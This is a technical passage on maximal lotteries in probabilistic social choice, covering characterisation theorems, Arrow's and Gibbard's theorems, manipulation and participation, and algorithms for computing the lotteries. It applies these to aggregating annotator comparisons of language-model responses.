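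With more alternatives, Brandl and colleagues assume that a rule satisfies the axioms but sometimes returns a lottery that isn't maximal. By adding clones and merging relabelled copies of the electorate, they turn this one violation into a solid region of elections in which the rule returns an even lottery over the same two or more alternatives. Part of this region has a Condorcet winner, and there the axioms force the rule to also return the lottery that picks this winner for certain. The rule then returns many lotteries throughout a region, which again contradicts decisiveness. So the rule returns only maximal lotteries. To show that it returns all of them, they take any maximal lottery and change the electorate slightly so that this lottery is the only maximal one. The rule must return it there and, by continuity, in the original election too.

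Neither axiom alone singles out maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship and the Borda rule satisfy population-consistency but not composition-consistency. The version of maximal lotteries that cubes the margins satisfies composition-consistency, but it can violate population-consistency when there are at least four alternatives. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins in two towns of equal size. In the first town, a fourth alternative d loses to a by 0.08 and beats b and c by 0.06. In the second, d loses to b by 0.08 and beats a and c by 0.06. Since 0.08³ is more than twice 0.06³, the cubed version gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each in both towns. In the merged electorate, d loses to a and b by only 0.01 but still beats c by 0.06. This means d beats the lottery chosen in both towns, so the cubed version must choose a different one.

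Anyone who finds composition-consistency too strong can use a different characterisation. Maximal lotteries are also the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, cloning-consistency and Condorcet-consistency, which requires electing a Condorcet winner when there is one. This version makes it easier to see where people could disagree. Random dictatorship satisfies the first two axioms, so someone who thinks 40% of the voters should get their way 40% of the time can accept those and reject Condorcet-consistency. The commitment to majority rule is less visible with composition-consistency, but it is still there, since b₁ gets all of b's probability with 60% of the votes.

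### Real electorates and finite lists of alternatives

The 2016 theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. This simplifies the proof, but most of social choice theory counts individual voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) transfers the results to electorates with a finite number of voters. It replaces decisiveness with the condition that when a rule returns several lotteries, adding one suitable voter leaves only one. It also requires that duplicating every voter leaves the result unchanged, and it weakens the continuity condition. The new theorem covers all probabilities, whereas the original covered only rational ones.

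The impossibility result for rules without lotteries also carries over, and the note proves it from population-consistency and cloning-consistency alone. The characterisation with Condorcet-consistency carries over too, for rules whose results can be described by fractions of whole numbers.

The note also shows which background conditions the main theorem depends on. Without decisiveness, for example, a rule that always accepts every lottery would satisfy both axioms. A rule that reverses everyone's ranking and then finds the maximal lottery also satisfies them, and is excluded only by the condition that a single voter should not be certain to get the worse of two alternatives. Whether the theorem needs the condition about duplicating voters is still open.

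A more important limitation is that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. Each election has finitely many, but the proof relies on adding as many clones as necessary. Brandl and Brandt show that with any finite number of possible alternatives from five up, some other rule satisfies both axioms and occasionally returns lotteries that aren't maximal. With four or more, another rule leaves out some of the maximal lotteries when there are several. They report that any rule satisfying the axioms still returns approximately maximal lotteries. It remains open whether finitely many alternatives are enough under the stricter conditions of the original framework. The assumption of infinitely many alternatives fits a language model, which can always produce another response, better than it fits a committee with a fixed list of four candidates.

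### Removing alternatives and avoiding waste

Maximal lotteries also satisfy agenda-consistency, which limits how a rule's choices can change when the list of alternatives changes. It has two parts. Contraction requires that if a rule chooses a lottery from a list, and every alternative the lottery might draw remains when the list is shortened, the rule also chooses that lottery from the shorter list. Expansion requires that a lottery chosen from each of two lists is also chosen from the two lists combined.

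Both follow from the definition. Shortening the list only removes rivals that the lottery has to withstand. When two lists merge, every rival on the combined list comes from one of the original lists, so the lottery already withstands it. In the earlier example of 100 delegates and four budget proposals, the maximal lottery gives proposal D no weight, so the division of the budget stays the same if D's sponsors withdraw it.

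The Borda rule violates contraction. In the 100-voter example it elects b from a, b and c, but if c drops out, a beats b by 65 to 35. The maximal lottery also changes when c drops out, from 50% a, 20% b and 30% c to a for certain. This doesn't violate contraction, because the original lottery could draw c.

Efficiency, in its simplest form, requires that y get probability zero if every voter prefers x to y. Maximal lotteries satisfy this. If one gave y some probability, we could form a second lottery by moving that probability to x. Everyone who prefers y to some other alternative also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every alternative, and strictly better against y itself. The second lottery would therefore beat the first, so the first couldn't have been maximal.

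A stronger version, ordinal efficiency, covers whole lotteries. It rules out a lottery if another would be at least as good for all voters and better for some, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. Within Fishburn's family, this property distinguished using margins from using only their signs. Maximal lotteries have it because the expected margin adds up all the voters' comparisons. If no voter is more likely to prefer the first lottery's draw, and at least one is more likely to prefer the second's, the sum favours the second. Random dictatorship is also ordinally efficient, so this axiom doesn't decide between the two rules. Two other common criteria, participation and strategyproofness, don't both favour the same rule.

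### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow sought a rule that turns voters' rankings into a ranking for the whole group, not just a choice. He imposed two conditions. The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's preference between x and y depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular voter.

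Majority voting on each pair meets both conditions and isn't a dictatorship, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Arrow suggested that lotteries, along with a broader idea of rationality, might avoid the impossibility. Kalai and Schmeidler showed in 1977 that lotteries alone aren't enough. With at least four alternatives, the impossibility remains if individuals and the group both compare lotteries by expected utility.

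One reason is that expected utility takes into account how strongly people feel. Brandl and Brandt give an example with two people and three alternatives, using utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first person gives x, y and z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The total is 4/3 for x and 1 for y, so the group prefers x. If the first person's utility for y rises to 1/2, the total for y becomes 3/2 and the group prefers y. This violates independence, because the group's preference between x and y has changed even though the first person still prefers x and the second still prefers y.

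Brandl and Brandt published their solution in *Econometrica* in 2020. They allow preferences between lotteries to form cycles, as in their earlier example with four alternatives. They require the two conditions mentioned there, on small changes and on mixtures, and a symmetry condition. Together, the three conditions lead to Fishburn's SSB utility.

Their first theorem assumes at least four alternatives and a reasonably wide range of possible preferences. Under these assumptions, if a rule treats all voters alike and meets Arrow's two conditions, then every voter must compare lotteries in the way described earlier, by preferring the one that is more likely to give the better draw, regardless of how strongly they prefer one alternative to another.

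The second theorem shows that, with at least five alternatives, the group's preferences must come from adding up the voters' SSB utilities with positive weights. If all voters count equally, the weights are equal and the result is pairwise utilitarianism, so the group's most preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

In these theorems, independence means that the group's preferences between lotteries over any set of alternatives depend only on the voters' preferences between lotteries over that set. For instance, the group's preferences between lotteries over a, b and c can't depend on where voters rank d. Maximal lotteries violate a stronger condition, under which the group's preference between any two lotteries depends only on how each voter compares those two.

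In the 100-voter example, the group is indifferent between the maximal lottery and choosing c for certain, even though 60 voters prefer c and only 40 prefer the lottery. If the 35 voters who rank b, c, a switch to c, b, a, they still prefer c to the lottery, so no voter's preference between the two options has changed. But the lottery's expected margin against c falls from 0 to −0.14, and the group now prefers c. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that with this stronger form of independence, their result would again become an impossibility.

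So maximal lotteries are the only rule that escapes Arrow's theorem under these particular conditions, but not in general. They also don't give the group a consistent ranking of all lotteries. Other rules escape the theorem when preferences are more limited. If each voter only divides the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable ones, approval voting, which ranks alternatives by how many voters accept them, meets Arrow's conditions and does produce a ranking. If voters didn't have to be treated alike, the group could also give some voters more weight than others without having a dictator.

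The most demanding assumption is about how voters compare lotteries, since it ignores how much someone dreads a bad result. The first theorem shows that no rule can let voters express such concerns while also treating all voters equally and satisfying both of Arrow's conditions. It doesn't show that people really compare lotteries as the assumption describes.

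## Can a voter gain by misreporting or staying away?

The guarantees so far apply to the preferences voters report. But voters who have a good idea of how others will vote may do better by misreporting their preferences. An election with 110 voters shows how this works with a maximal lottery.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, b, c |
| 35 | b, c, a |
| 25 | c, a, b |
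| 10 | c, b, a |

Here a beats b by 65 to 45, b beats c by 75 to 35, and c beats a by 70 to 40. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 40/90, b 30/90 and c 20/90.

Suppose the last ten voters report c, a, b. This changes only the comparison between a and b, which a now wins by 75 to 35. The lottery becomes 40/110 for a, 30/110 for b and 40/110 for c.

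| Chance of drawing | If the ten are honest | If the ten misreport |
|---|---|---|
| c, their first choice | 22.2% | 36.4% |
| c or b, their first or second choice | 55.6% | 63.6% |

One lottery stochastically dominates another for a voter if, however far down the ranking the voter draws a line, it is at least as likely to give something above the line, and for some line it is more likely. The second column dominates the first for the ten voters, so they gain however strong their preferences are. If their utilities are u(c), u(b) and u(a), their expected utility is

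u(a) + P(c or b) · (u(b) − u(a)) + P(c) · (u(c) − u(b))

Both probabilities rise, and neither difference in utility is negative. One of the ten acting alone also gains slightly, because the chance of c rises to 23.9% and the chance of c or b to 56.5%.

In a small electorate, a single voter can change much more. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters. Two rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and one ranks c > a > b. The lottery gives 60% to a and 20% each to b and c. If one of the b > c > a voters reports c > a > b instead, the lottery gives 60% to c and 20% each to a and b. The misreport moves 40 percentage points from that voter's last choice to their second.

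### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that almost every rule has this problem. He called a rule strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. With three or more alternatives, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another. Without equal treatment, some voters could be more likely to be drawn than others. Brandl and colleagues note that this corollary of Gibbard's theorem is usually credited to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

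Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if the draw selects it, and then its top choice wins. Voters therefore do best to rank their real first choice at the top. In the 110-voter example, the rule gives a a probability of 40/110 and b and c 35/110 each. The ten voters can't improve on this by swapping a and b on their ballots.

Gibbard's full theorem explains why, with three or more alternatives, only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and efficient. Every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that depend on a single voter's ballot and rules under which only two alternatives can ever win, as when a group draws two candidates and holds a majority vote between them. If every voter ranks a first, an efficient rule must choose a for certain, so the mixture can't include a rule limited to b and c. The same argument rules out every other pair, because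 everyone's favourite could lie outside it. The remaining rules each depend on one voter, and they must choose that voter's favourite because all the other voters might rank it first too.

Maximal lotteries are efficient and aren't a random dictatorship, so the theorem implies that some voter can manipulate them in some election, but not how often this happens. Brandt and colleagues report that manipulation is possible in most elections in which every alternative loses to another, if voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better draw.

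Maximal lotteries do well in several earlier results that compare lotteries this way, but the comparison helps little here. Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more alternatives and an odd number of voters, five or more, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategyproof under this comparison. Even without the Condorcet requirement, no strategyproof rule for four or more alternatives can treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike and be efficient under the same comparison, except possibly in a few very small electorates.

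In 1970 Richard Potthoff proposed a rule that avoids this problem when there are exactly three alternatives and no tied majorities. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each alternative a one-in-three chance. Under this rule, the ten voters in the example would gain nothing from their misreport, because the majorities form a cycle either way. However, the rule ignores how large the majorities are.

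### More support can mean a lower probability

Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity in this example. A rule is monotonic if raising an alternative on some ballots never reduces its probability. The ten voters moved a up from third place to second and left the order of b and c unchanged, yet a's probability fell from 44.4% to 36.4%. Fishburn noted in 1984 that this can happen.

This happens because a's probability depends on its share of a total. The margin between b and c sets a's part of that total, and the ten voters didn't change that margin. But they increased the margin between a and b, which sets c's part, so a's share shrank.

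What can't happen is that a loses ground to the alternative it was raised above. Suppose x rises above y on some ballots, which adds δ to M(x,y) and changes no other comparison. Let p be the maximal lottery before the change and p′ the one after it, with margin matrices M and M′. Then p′^T M′ p and p^T M p′ are both at least zero, and adding them gives

δ · (p′(x) · p(y) − p′(y) · p(x)) ≥ 0

So x's probability relative to y's never falls. In the example, the ratio of a's probability to b's is 4 to 3 both before and after. Brandt's table in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* compares voting rules on a list of paradoxes. It marks maximal lotteries as free of the "additional support" paradox but puts only that mark in brackets, which this may explain.

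The version that uses only the signs of the margins does better with three alternatives. If there are no ties, each alternative in a cycle gets a probability of one third. Raising an alternative either leaves the cycle in place or turns its one defeat into a victory, so that it wins for certain. With more alternatives, this version can fail too, as in the following case with eight.

| Alternative | Beats |
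|---|---|
| x | z, v |
| y | x, v, w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ |
| z | y, w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ |
| v | z, w₁, w₂ |
| w₁ | x, w₂, w₃ |
| w₂ | x, w₃, w₄ |
| w₃ | x, w₄, v |
| w₄ | x, v, w₁ |

The lottery gives x, y and z a probability of 1/3 each, because every other alternative loses to two of them. If enough voters then raise x above y for x to beat y instead of losing to it, x and z get 3/11 each, v and the four w's get 1/11 each, and y gets nothing. The probability of x therefore drops from 33% to 27%, even though x now beats y.

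### When there is a Condorcet winner

The manipulations above all start from a cycle. *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) proves that if honest ballots produce a Condorcet winner, no voter can gain by misreporting, and neither can a bloc of voters with the same ranking. Rémi Peyre had sketched this result in a popular article. The theorem applies to the version of the rule that uses only the signs of the majority margins, and it assumes that voters compare two lotteries by which is more likely to give the better outcome when one draw is taken from each.

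Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a bloc of voters misreports. The bloc's honest votes already went against x wherever it preferred the other alternative, so x still beats every alternative the bloc prefers to it. Any alternative that now beats x must be one the bloc likes less. The new maximal lottery doesn't lose to x, so it is at least as likely to draw something that beats x as something that loses to x. It is therefore at least as likely to give the bloc something worse than x as something better.

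With margins, the result still holds for a single voter, who can change each margin by at most two votes. One of Hoang's examples can be used to show that it doesn't hold for blocs.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | x, y, z |
| 3 | y, x, z |
| 3 | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, y, x |

Here y is the Condorcet winner, beating x by 8 to 7 and z by 13 to 2. If the seven voters in the first row report x, z, y, then z beats y by 9 to 6 and there is a cycle.

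| Rule | Result after the seven misreport |
|---|---|
| Schulze method | x for certain |
| Maximal lottery with margins | x 33%, y 56%, z 11% |
| Maximal lottery with signs | x, y and z 33% each |

Hoang uses the example against the Schulze method, which gives the seven exactly what they want. The seven also gain with margins, because the draw is better than y a third of the time and worse only a ninth of the time. These chances are equal with signs, which is an advantage of that version, although the version with margins is the efficient one.

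Both versions are open to manipulation if voters care enough about their first choice. Someone in the bloc who strongly prefers x and sees little difference between y and z would rather have an equal chance of x, y and z than get y for certain. Hoang points out that real voters may be averse to risk, which would make manipulation less tempting.

Hoang shows, using only four alternatives and seven voters, that no rule that elects Condorcet winners can always prevent a bloc of voters with different rankings from gaining together. The version with signs does resist every group if there is a Condorcet winner and preferences follow a single left-to-right line, with each voter liking alternatives less the further they are from that voter's favourite. The version with margins doesn't have this property, as the 15 voters above show, since their preferences follow such a line with y in the middle.

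Groups of voters can also gain by misreporting under random dictatorship. Suppose there are two voters, one who ranks a, c, b and one who ranks b, c, a. If they report honestly, a and b each have an even chance of winning. But if both like c almost as much as their favourite, they can agree to put c first and get it for certain.

According to Brandl and colleagues, both rules do satisfy a much weaker condition called ST-group-strategyproofness, which probabilistic versions of most common voting rules violate. ST stands for "sure thing", a stricter test of when one lottery is better than another. The ten voters in the opening example gain by stochastic dominance, but their gain must fail this stricter test, because maximal lotteries satisfy the condition. The condition therefore offers little protection against the kind of manipulation described here.

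### Staying away

Voters can also try to influence the result by not voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner and never uses lotteries, a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting, which is known as the no-show paradox. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, show that maximal lotteries avoid this paradox, provided that voters comparing two lotteries prefer the one more likely to give the better outcome when one outcome is drawn from each.

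Suppose a group is deciding whether to vote. Let p be the maximal lottery if it votes and q the maximal lottery if it doesn't. Among the whole electorate, p does at least as well as q. Among everyone outside the group, q does at least as well as p. Adding the group's votes to the outsiders' votes gives those of the whole electorate, so the group's votes must favour p or be evenly balanced. A single voter therefore never gets a worse result by voting. In a larger group, some members may lose, but the group's total gains are at least as large as its total losses.

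Whether a voter can gain by misreporting or staying away depends heavily on how voters compare lotteries. If the ten voters who rank c over b over a stay away, the remaining 100 are the electorate from the earlier example.

| Chance of drawing | If the ten vote | If the ten stay away |
|---|---|---|
| c | 22.2% | 30% |
| b | 33.3% | 20% |
| a | 44.4% | 50% |

A draw from the first lottery is better for them than a draw from the second 32.2% of the time and worse equally often, so neither lottery is better for them by this comparison. But voting reduces the chance that their favourite, c, wins, so those who care only about c do better by staying at home. Those who mainly want to avoid a do better by voting.

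*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that with at least four alternatives and 12 voters, no lottery rule that elects Condorcet winners can guarantee every voter, whatever their utilities, at least as much expected utility from voting as from staying away. Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker condition, that no group can stay away and give every member a lottery that stochastically dominates the one they would get by voting.

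Random dictatorship gives individuals a stronger reason to vote than a maximal lottery does. Each extra ballot raises the chance of that voter's favourite, unless it is already certain to win. With a maximal lottery, one more ballot often changes nothing because there is already a Condorcet winner. But under random dictatorship, a group can do better by staying away. Suppose five people are certain to vote and all rank a first. Five others are deciding whether to vote: three rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. If these five stay away, a wins for certain. If they vote, b and c each get a 10% chance, which leaves three of them worse off and the other two as likely to gain as to lose. A maximal lottery elects a whether or not they vote.

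Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove that any rule based on rankings must return maximal lotteries if it satisfies participation in this group sense, elects Condorcet winners and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated.

### Annotators who want to steer a model

These theorems model voters in elections, not the people who compare a language model's responses, but they do show what a strategic annotator could try if developers trained the model towards a maximal lottery. The ten voters in the opening example needed to lie about only one comparison. Annotators who prefer response c could likewise falsely mark a as better than b whenever they see that pair, while judging every pair that includes c honestly.

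This takes some knowledge of what other annotators think. If honest judgements make b the Condorcet winner by a narrow majority over a, the same lie can guarantee that a wins, the result these annotators like least. An annotator who sees only a few pairs and doesn't know the overall majorities can't easily tell the two situations apart, but a coordinated group with access to earlier comparison data could.

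Peyre's result also applies to annotators who never give a complete ranking, since the proof uses only pairwise votes. But it rules out gains by blocs only if developers use the signs of the majorities. If they use the margins, a large enough bloc with the same preferences can gain even when there is a Condorcet winner, as the seven voters did.

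## How is a maximal lottery computed?

For three alternatives in a cycle, a simple formula gives the maximal lottery. Larger sets of alternatives need an algorithm. A linear program finds the lottery when all the margins are known, and a step-by-step method can approach it when the only data come from a stream of voters, each answering one question at a time.

### The linear program

A linear program maximises one quantity, subject to constraints that involve only sums of multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities p(x) and a number t, the lottery's worst average margin against any alternative.

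- Maximise t.
- For every alternative y, the sum of p(x) · M(x,y) over all x must be at least t.
- The probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be negative.

The largest possible t is always zero, the value of the margin game. Brandt and Brandl use an example with 12 voters and four alternatives.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | c, a, b, d |
| 3 | d, b, c, a |

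Here a beats b by 9 to 3, b beats c by 8 to 4, c beats a by 7 to 5, and all three beat d by 9 to 3. With t = 0, the program has one condition for each alternative:

- against a: −1/2·p(b) + 1/6·p(c) − 1/2·p(d) ≥ 0
- against b: 1/2·p(a) − 1/3·p(c) − 1/2·p(d) ≥ 0
- against c: −1/6·p(a) + 1/3·p(b) − 1/2·p(d) ≥ 0
- against d: 1/2·p(a) + 1/2·p(b) + 1/2·p(c) ≥ 0

If we multiply the lines for a, b and c by 2, 1 and 3 and add them up, everything cancels except −3·p(d). None of the lines can be negative, so this sum can't be either, and p(d) must be zero. The sum is then zero, so each of the three lines must equal zero, which gives p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = 2 : 1 : 3. The maximal lottery is 1/3 a, 1/6 b and 1/2 c.

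Checking that a lottery is maximal is much easier than finding one, and anyone with the margins can do it without trusting the software that found the lottery. Putting these probabilities into the four lines gives 0, 0, 0 and 1/2. None of these is negative, so the lottery is maximal. If ties allow several maximal lotteries, which one the program returns depends on the software.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, compute maximal lotteries over language models and note that the program can also include practical limits such as a budget. Suppose model c is expensive, and the budget allows using it at most 30% of the time. The best lottery is then about 53% a, 17% b and 30% c, with t = −1/30. It loses to a and to c by about 0.03 each, so the limit slightly weakens the usual guarantee.

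### Running time and the size of the support

Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some other rules that elect Condorcet winners are also fast to compute. Lanctot and colleagues give running times of about m² steps for Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, and m³ for the Schulze method, where m is the number of alternatives.

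Kemeny's rule is much harder to compute. It selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and m alternatives have m! possible rankings, which is about 3.6 million for ten alternatives and 2.4 quintillion for 20. Algorithms can skip many of these rankings, but the problem is NP-hard, and Brandt and Brandl note that the running time of every known algorithm for such voting rules grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

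A language model has too many possible responses to list. Models build responses from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses, so nobody could write down the margin matrix, let alone solve the linear program.

Even with many alternatives, a maximal lottery may give positive probability to only a few of them (its support). Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig (2014) in which the support contained fewer than four alternatives on average, under several assumptions about voters' preferences and with up to 30 alternatives. This average includes elections with a Condorcet winner, where the support is a single alternative, so the average across the other elections is higher. Random dictatorship, by contrast, gives some probability to every alternative in almost all elections.

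There is also a guarantee for very long lists. Khalaf and colleagues prove a result that implies that, for any ε between 0 and 1, some lottery with at most

(8/ε²) · log(4m)

alternatives in its support loses to no alternative by more than ε. A sampling argument shows why the logarithm appears. Suppose we draw k times from a maximal lottery and give each alternative its share of the draws. The chance that this sample does worse than the original by more than ε against a particular rival shrinks exponentially as k grows. So k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rivals for the sample to do well against all of them at once.

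With 30 alternatives and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,800, which is useless because it exceeds the number of alternatives. With 10^47 alternatives, it is about 88,000. A tiny fraction of the possible responses is therefore enough to come within 0.1 of the full guarantee, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Learning the lottery by repeated play

Another method is to play the margin game many times and adjust the lottery after each round. Multiplicative weights is a standard way to do this. It starts with equal weights on all the alternatives. In each round t, it turns the weights into a lottery p_t by dividing them by their total, and calculates each alternative's average margin against a draw from p_t. It then updates the weights:

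new weight of x = old weight of x · e^(η · average margin of x over p_t)

The step size η is a small positive number. Each step increases the weight of alternatives that beat the current lottery and reduces the weight of those that lose to it.

This is a no-regret method, which means that a player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is how much better the player would have done by writing down the same alternative in every round, choosing the best one with hindsight.

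A player using this method against a copy of itself earns exactly zero in each round, because the two lotteries are the same. Its regret is therefore the total that the best fixed alternative would have won against the sequence of lotteries. Dividing this total by the number of rounds, T, gives that alternative's margin over the average lottery. So if the average regret is at most ε, no alternative beats the average lottery by more than ε. With a suitable step size, the average regret of multiplicative weights is at most √(2·ln(m)/T), so with four alternatives, about 28,000 rounds guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

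The lotteries p_t themselves may never converge. In the small cycle where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 1/3, the current lottery might be 50% x, 25% y and 25% z. Against this lottery, x breaks even, y loses by 1/12 and z wins by 1/12, so z's probability rises and y's falls. Once z is common, y's probability starts to rise, and once y is common, x's does, so the lottery moves around the equal split instead of towards it.

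The lottery even drifts away from the equal split. In this cycle, the three average margins add up to zero, so an update leaves the product of the three weights unchanged. But the total weight rises slightly, because e^s is always at least 1 + s, and dividing by the new total lowers the product of the three probabilities. That product is highest when each probability is 1/3, so lowering it moves the lottery further from the equal split.

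The average still converges because the phases in which x, y and z are too common cancel out. The result should therefore be the average of all the lotteries so far, not the latest one. For a short list, averaging only requires a running total, but it is much harder when each lottery is a separate version of a large language model.

### Drawing balls from an urn

In *Theoretical Economics* in 2024, Brandt and Brandl published a process that finds the lottery without anyone calculating a margin. It uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an alternative, and the starting mix doesn't matter. Most rounds go as follows:

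1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls at random.
2. The voter picks the alternative they prefer, which becomes the group's decision for that round. If both balls carry the same label, that alternative wins and the urn stays as it is.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's label and puts both balls back.

Occasionally, with a small probability r, a mutation replaces the vote. Someone draws one ball, gives it a random label and puts it back.

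Leaving mutation aside, the number of balls labelled x changes in each round by an average of

2 · (share of balls labelled x) · (average margin of x over the balls in the urn)

Alternatives that beat the current mix therefore become more common, just as they gain weight in multiplicative weights, but this process uses voters' answers instead of the margin matrix.

Replacing the losing ball is essential, because if the urn always kept equal numbers of each label, alternatives would win rounds in proportion to their Borda scores. If all the voters decided each round by majority, the urn would approach the version of maximal lotteries that uses only the signs of the margins.

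Mutation is also necessary. Without it, a label that disappears from the urn can't return, so chance would eventually remove every label but one. But mutation moves the labels slightly towards equal shares, so the rate has to be low.

Brandt and Brandl simulated the process for the example with a, b, c and d, using 900 voters who held the three rankings in the same proportions. They started with equal shares in an urn of 50,000 balls and ran ten million rounds at a mutation rate of 0.01. The shares approached the maximal lottery of 1/3 a, 1/6 b, 1/2 c and no d, but they can't match it exactly at this mutation rate. Calculations show that when votes and mutations balance, d keeps well under 1% of the balls, and the other shares are off by less than one percentage point.

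The theorem covers any election. Suppose the group wants the urn to be within 0.01 of a maximal lottery in at least 99% of rounds. Any low enough mutation rate will achieve this in the long run with probability 1, if the urn has enough balls for that rate. The chance of missing the target over the first n rounds eventually falls exponentially as n grows. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the group's decisions also come close to the lottery's probabilities. However, Brandt and Brandl give an explicit number of balls only for elections with a Condorcet winner.

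The process can be quick in those elections. In another simulation, with 900 voters, 50 balls and a mutation rate of 0.02, the Condorcet winner held at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. Only 160 voters had answered a question by round 177. The result would be just as likely with nine million voters, because only the margins matter.

When there is a cycle, the urn can collect preferences very inefficiently. Asking each of the 900 voters about all six pairs takes 5,400 answers and gives the exact margins, whereas the simulation used around six million answers over its ten million rounds. When the shares are close to the maximal lottery, both balls carry the same label in about four rounds out of ten, so the voter has nothing to choose. The urn is more useful when voters come and go or change their minds, or when nobody wants to give a central authority a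 full ranking. A voter who cares only about the current round also has no reason to lie, although one who thinks ahead may be able to influence later rounds. But in some rounds the urn will select an alternative that the maximal lottery would never draw, such as d.

### Different lotteries for different users

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urn with a neural network so that the lottery can depend on information about the user. The network takes in a description of the user, such as past behaviour, and returns a number of balls for each alternative. The algorithm draws two alternatives in proportion to these numbers, and the user chooses one. The algorithm then adds one ball for the winner, removes one for the loser, and trains the network to move its output towards the new numbers. It also makes occasional random changes, as in the original process.

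If the network could store a separate result for each type of user, this would be much like running one urn per type. A network can also apply what it learns from one user to similar ones. In Heymann's model, each user has fixed preferences, and the disagreement comes from users whom the system can't tell apart. A more informative description therefore leaves less disagreement to aggregate, and a system that could identify everyone's favourite wouldn't need a lottery.

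Heymann found that the network's output kept oscillating when preferences formed a cycle, but its average over time converged. He therefore trained a second network on the first network's recorded probabilities to average out the oscillations.

He tested the method on artificial data in which users and alternatives were points on a plane and users preferred the closest alternatives. The system's only information about a user was which square of a grid they were in. In all five results he reports, the second network won 50% of comparisons against the maximal lotteries that a linear program found for each square, which is the best possible result against them. It won 62% to 78% of comparisons against Borda winners.

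The comparison with Borda is hard to interpret because Heymann describes Borda winners both for single squares and for all users together, but doesn't specify in the results which kind the network was compared with. A single winner for everyone would do badly against almost any method that adapts to the user, so the gap may come from personalisation rather than maximal lotteries. Heymann presents the experiments as preliminary and leaves large-scale testing to later work.

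### Noisy and missing comparisons

Developers rarely know the exact margins, because they have only a sample of judgements. Khalaf and colleagues estimate the margin for each pair from the comparisons that annotators made of it.

If every estimated margin is within ε of the true one, a lottery that is maximal for the estimates loses to any rival by at most ε, because its result against a rival is a weighted average of margins and the error in that average can't exceed the largest error in those margins. With ten alternatives, about 1,500 independent comparisons for each of the 45 pairs, or 67,000 in total, are enough to estimate every margin to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating them to within 0.01 takes 100 times as many.

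Sampling error can change the lottery's probabilities far more than it weakens the guarantee. In the 12-voter example, c beats a by 7 to 5. If 100 random annotators with these preferences compare a with c, there is about a 4% chance that most of them choose a. If the other estimates are right, a then appears to be the Condorcet winner, and its probability rises from 33% to 100%. But the true loss is only 1/6, the margin by which c beats a.

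Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of comparisons. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that sees some context, such as a search query, picks two of K possible actions and finds out only which one wins. The learner chooses among N rules, each assigning an action to every context. The von Neumann winner is a maximal lottery over these rules.

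One of their algorithms has two no-regret learners compete against each other and returns the average of one learner's lotteries. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers of comparisons needed to get within ε of a von Neumann winner with probability at least 1 − δ are as follows.

| How the learner picks pairs | Comparisons needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | K² · ln(N/δ) / ε² | many go to actions that are clearly losing |
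| Two competing learners | K · ln(N/δ) / ε² | time and memory grow with the number of rules |

Competing learners need fewer comparisons, by a factor of about K, because they gradually stop choosing weak actions. In both cases the number of comparisons depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand rules to a million at most roughly doubles it. But the competing learners must track every rule, which is impractical for very large sets. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that avoid this by using an ordinary classification method to search the rules, but these learn from pairs chosen uniformly at random.

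Existing datasets often contain pairs of alternatives that nobody compared. Khalaf and colleagues set the margin for such pairs to zero, as if the two alternatives had tied, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose nobody in the 12-voter example compares a with b. Replacing the true margin of 1/2 with zero removes c from every maximal lottery, although c has the highest probability under the true margin. The lottery that always picks b also becomes maximal, although 9 of the 12 voters prefer a to b.

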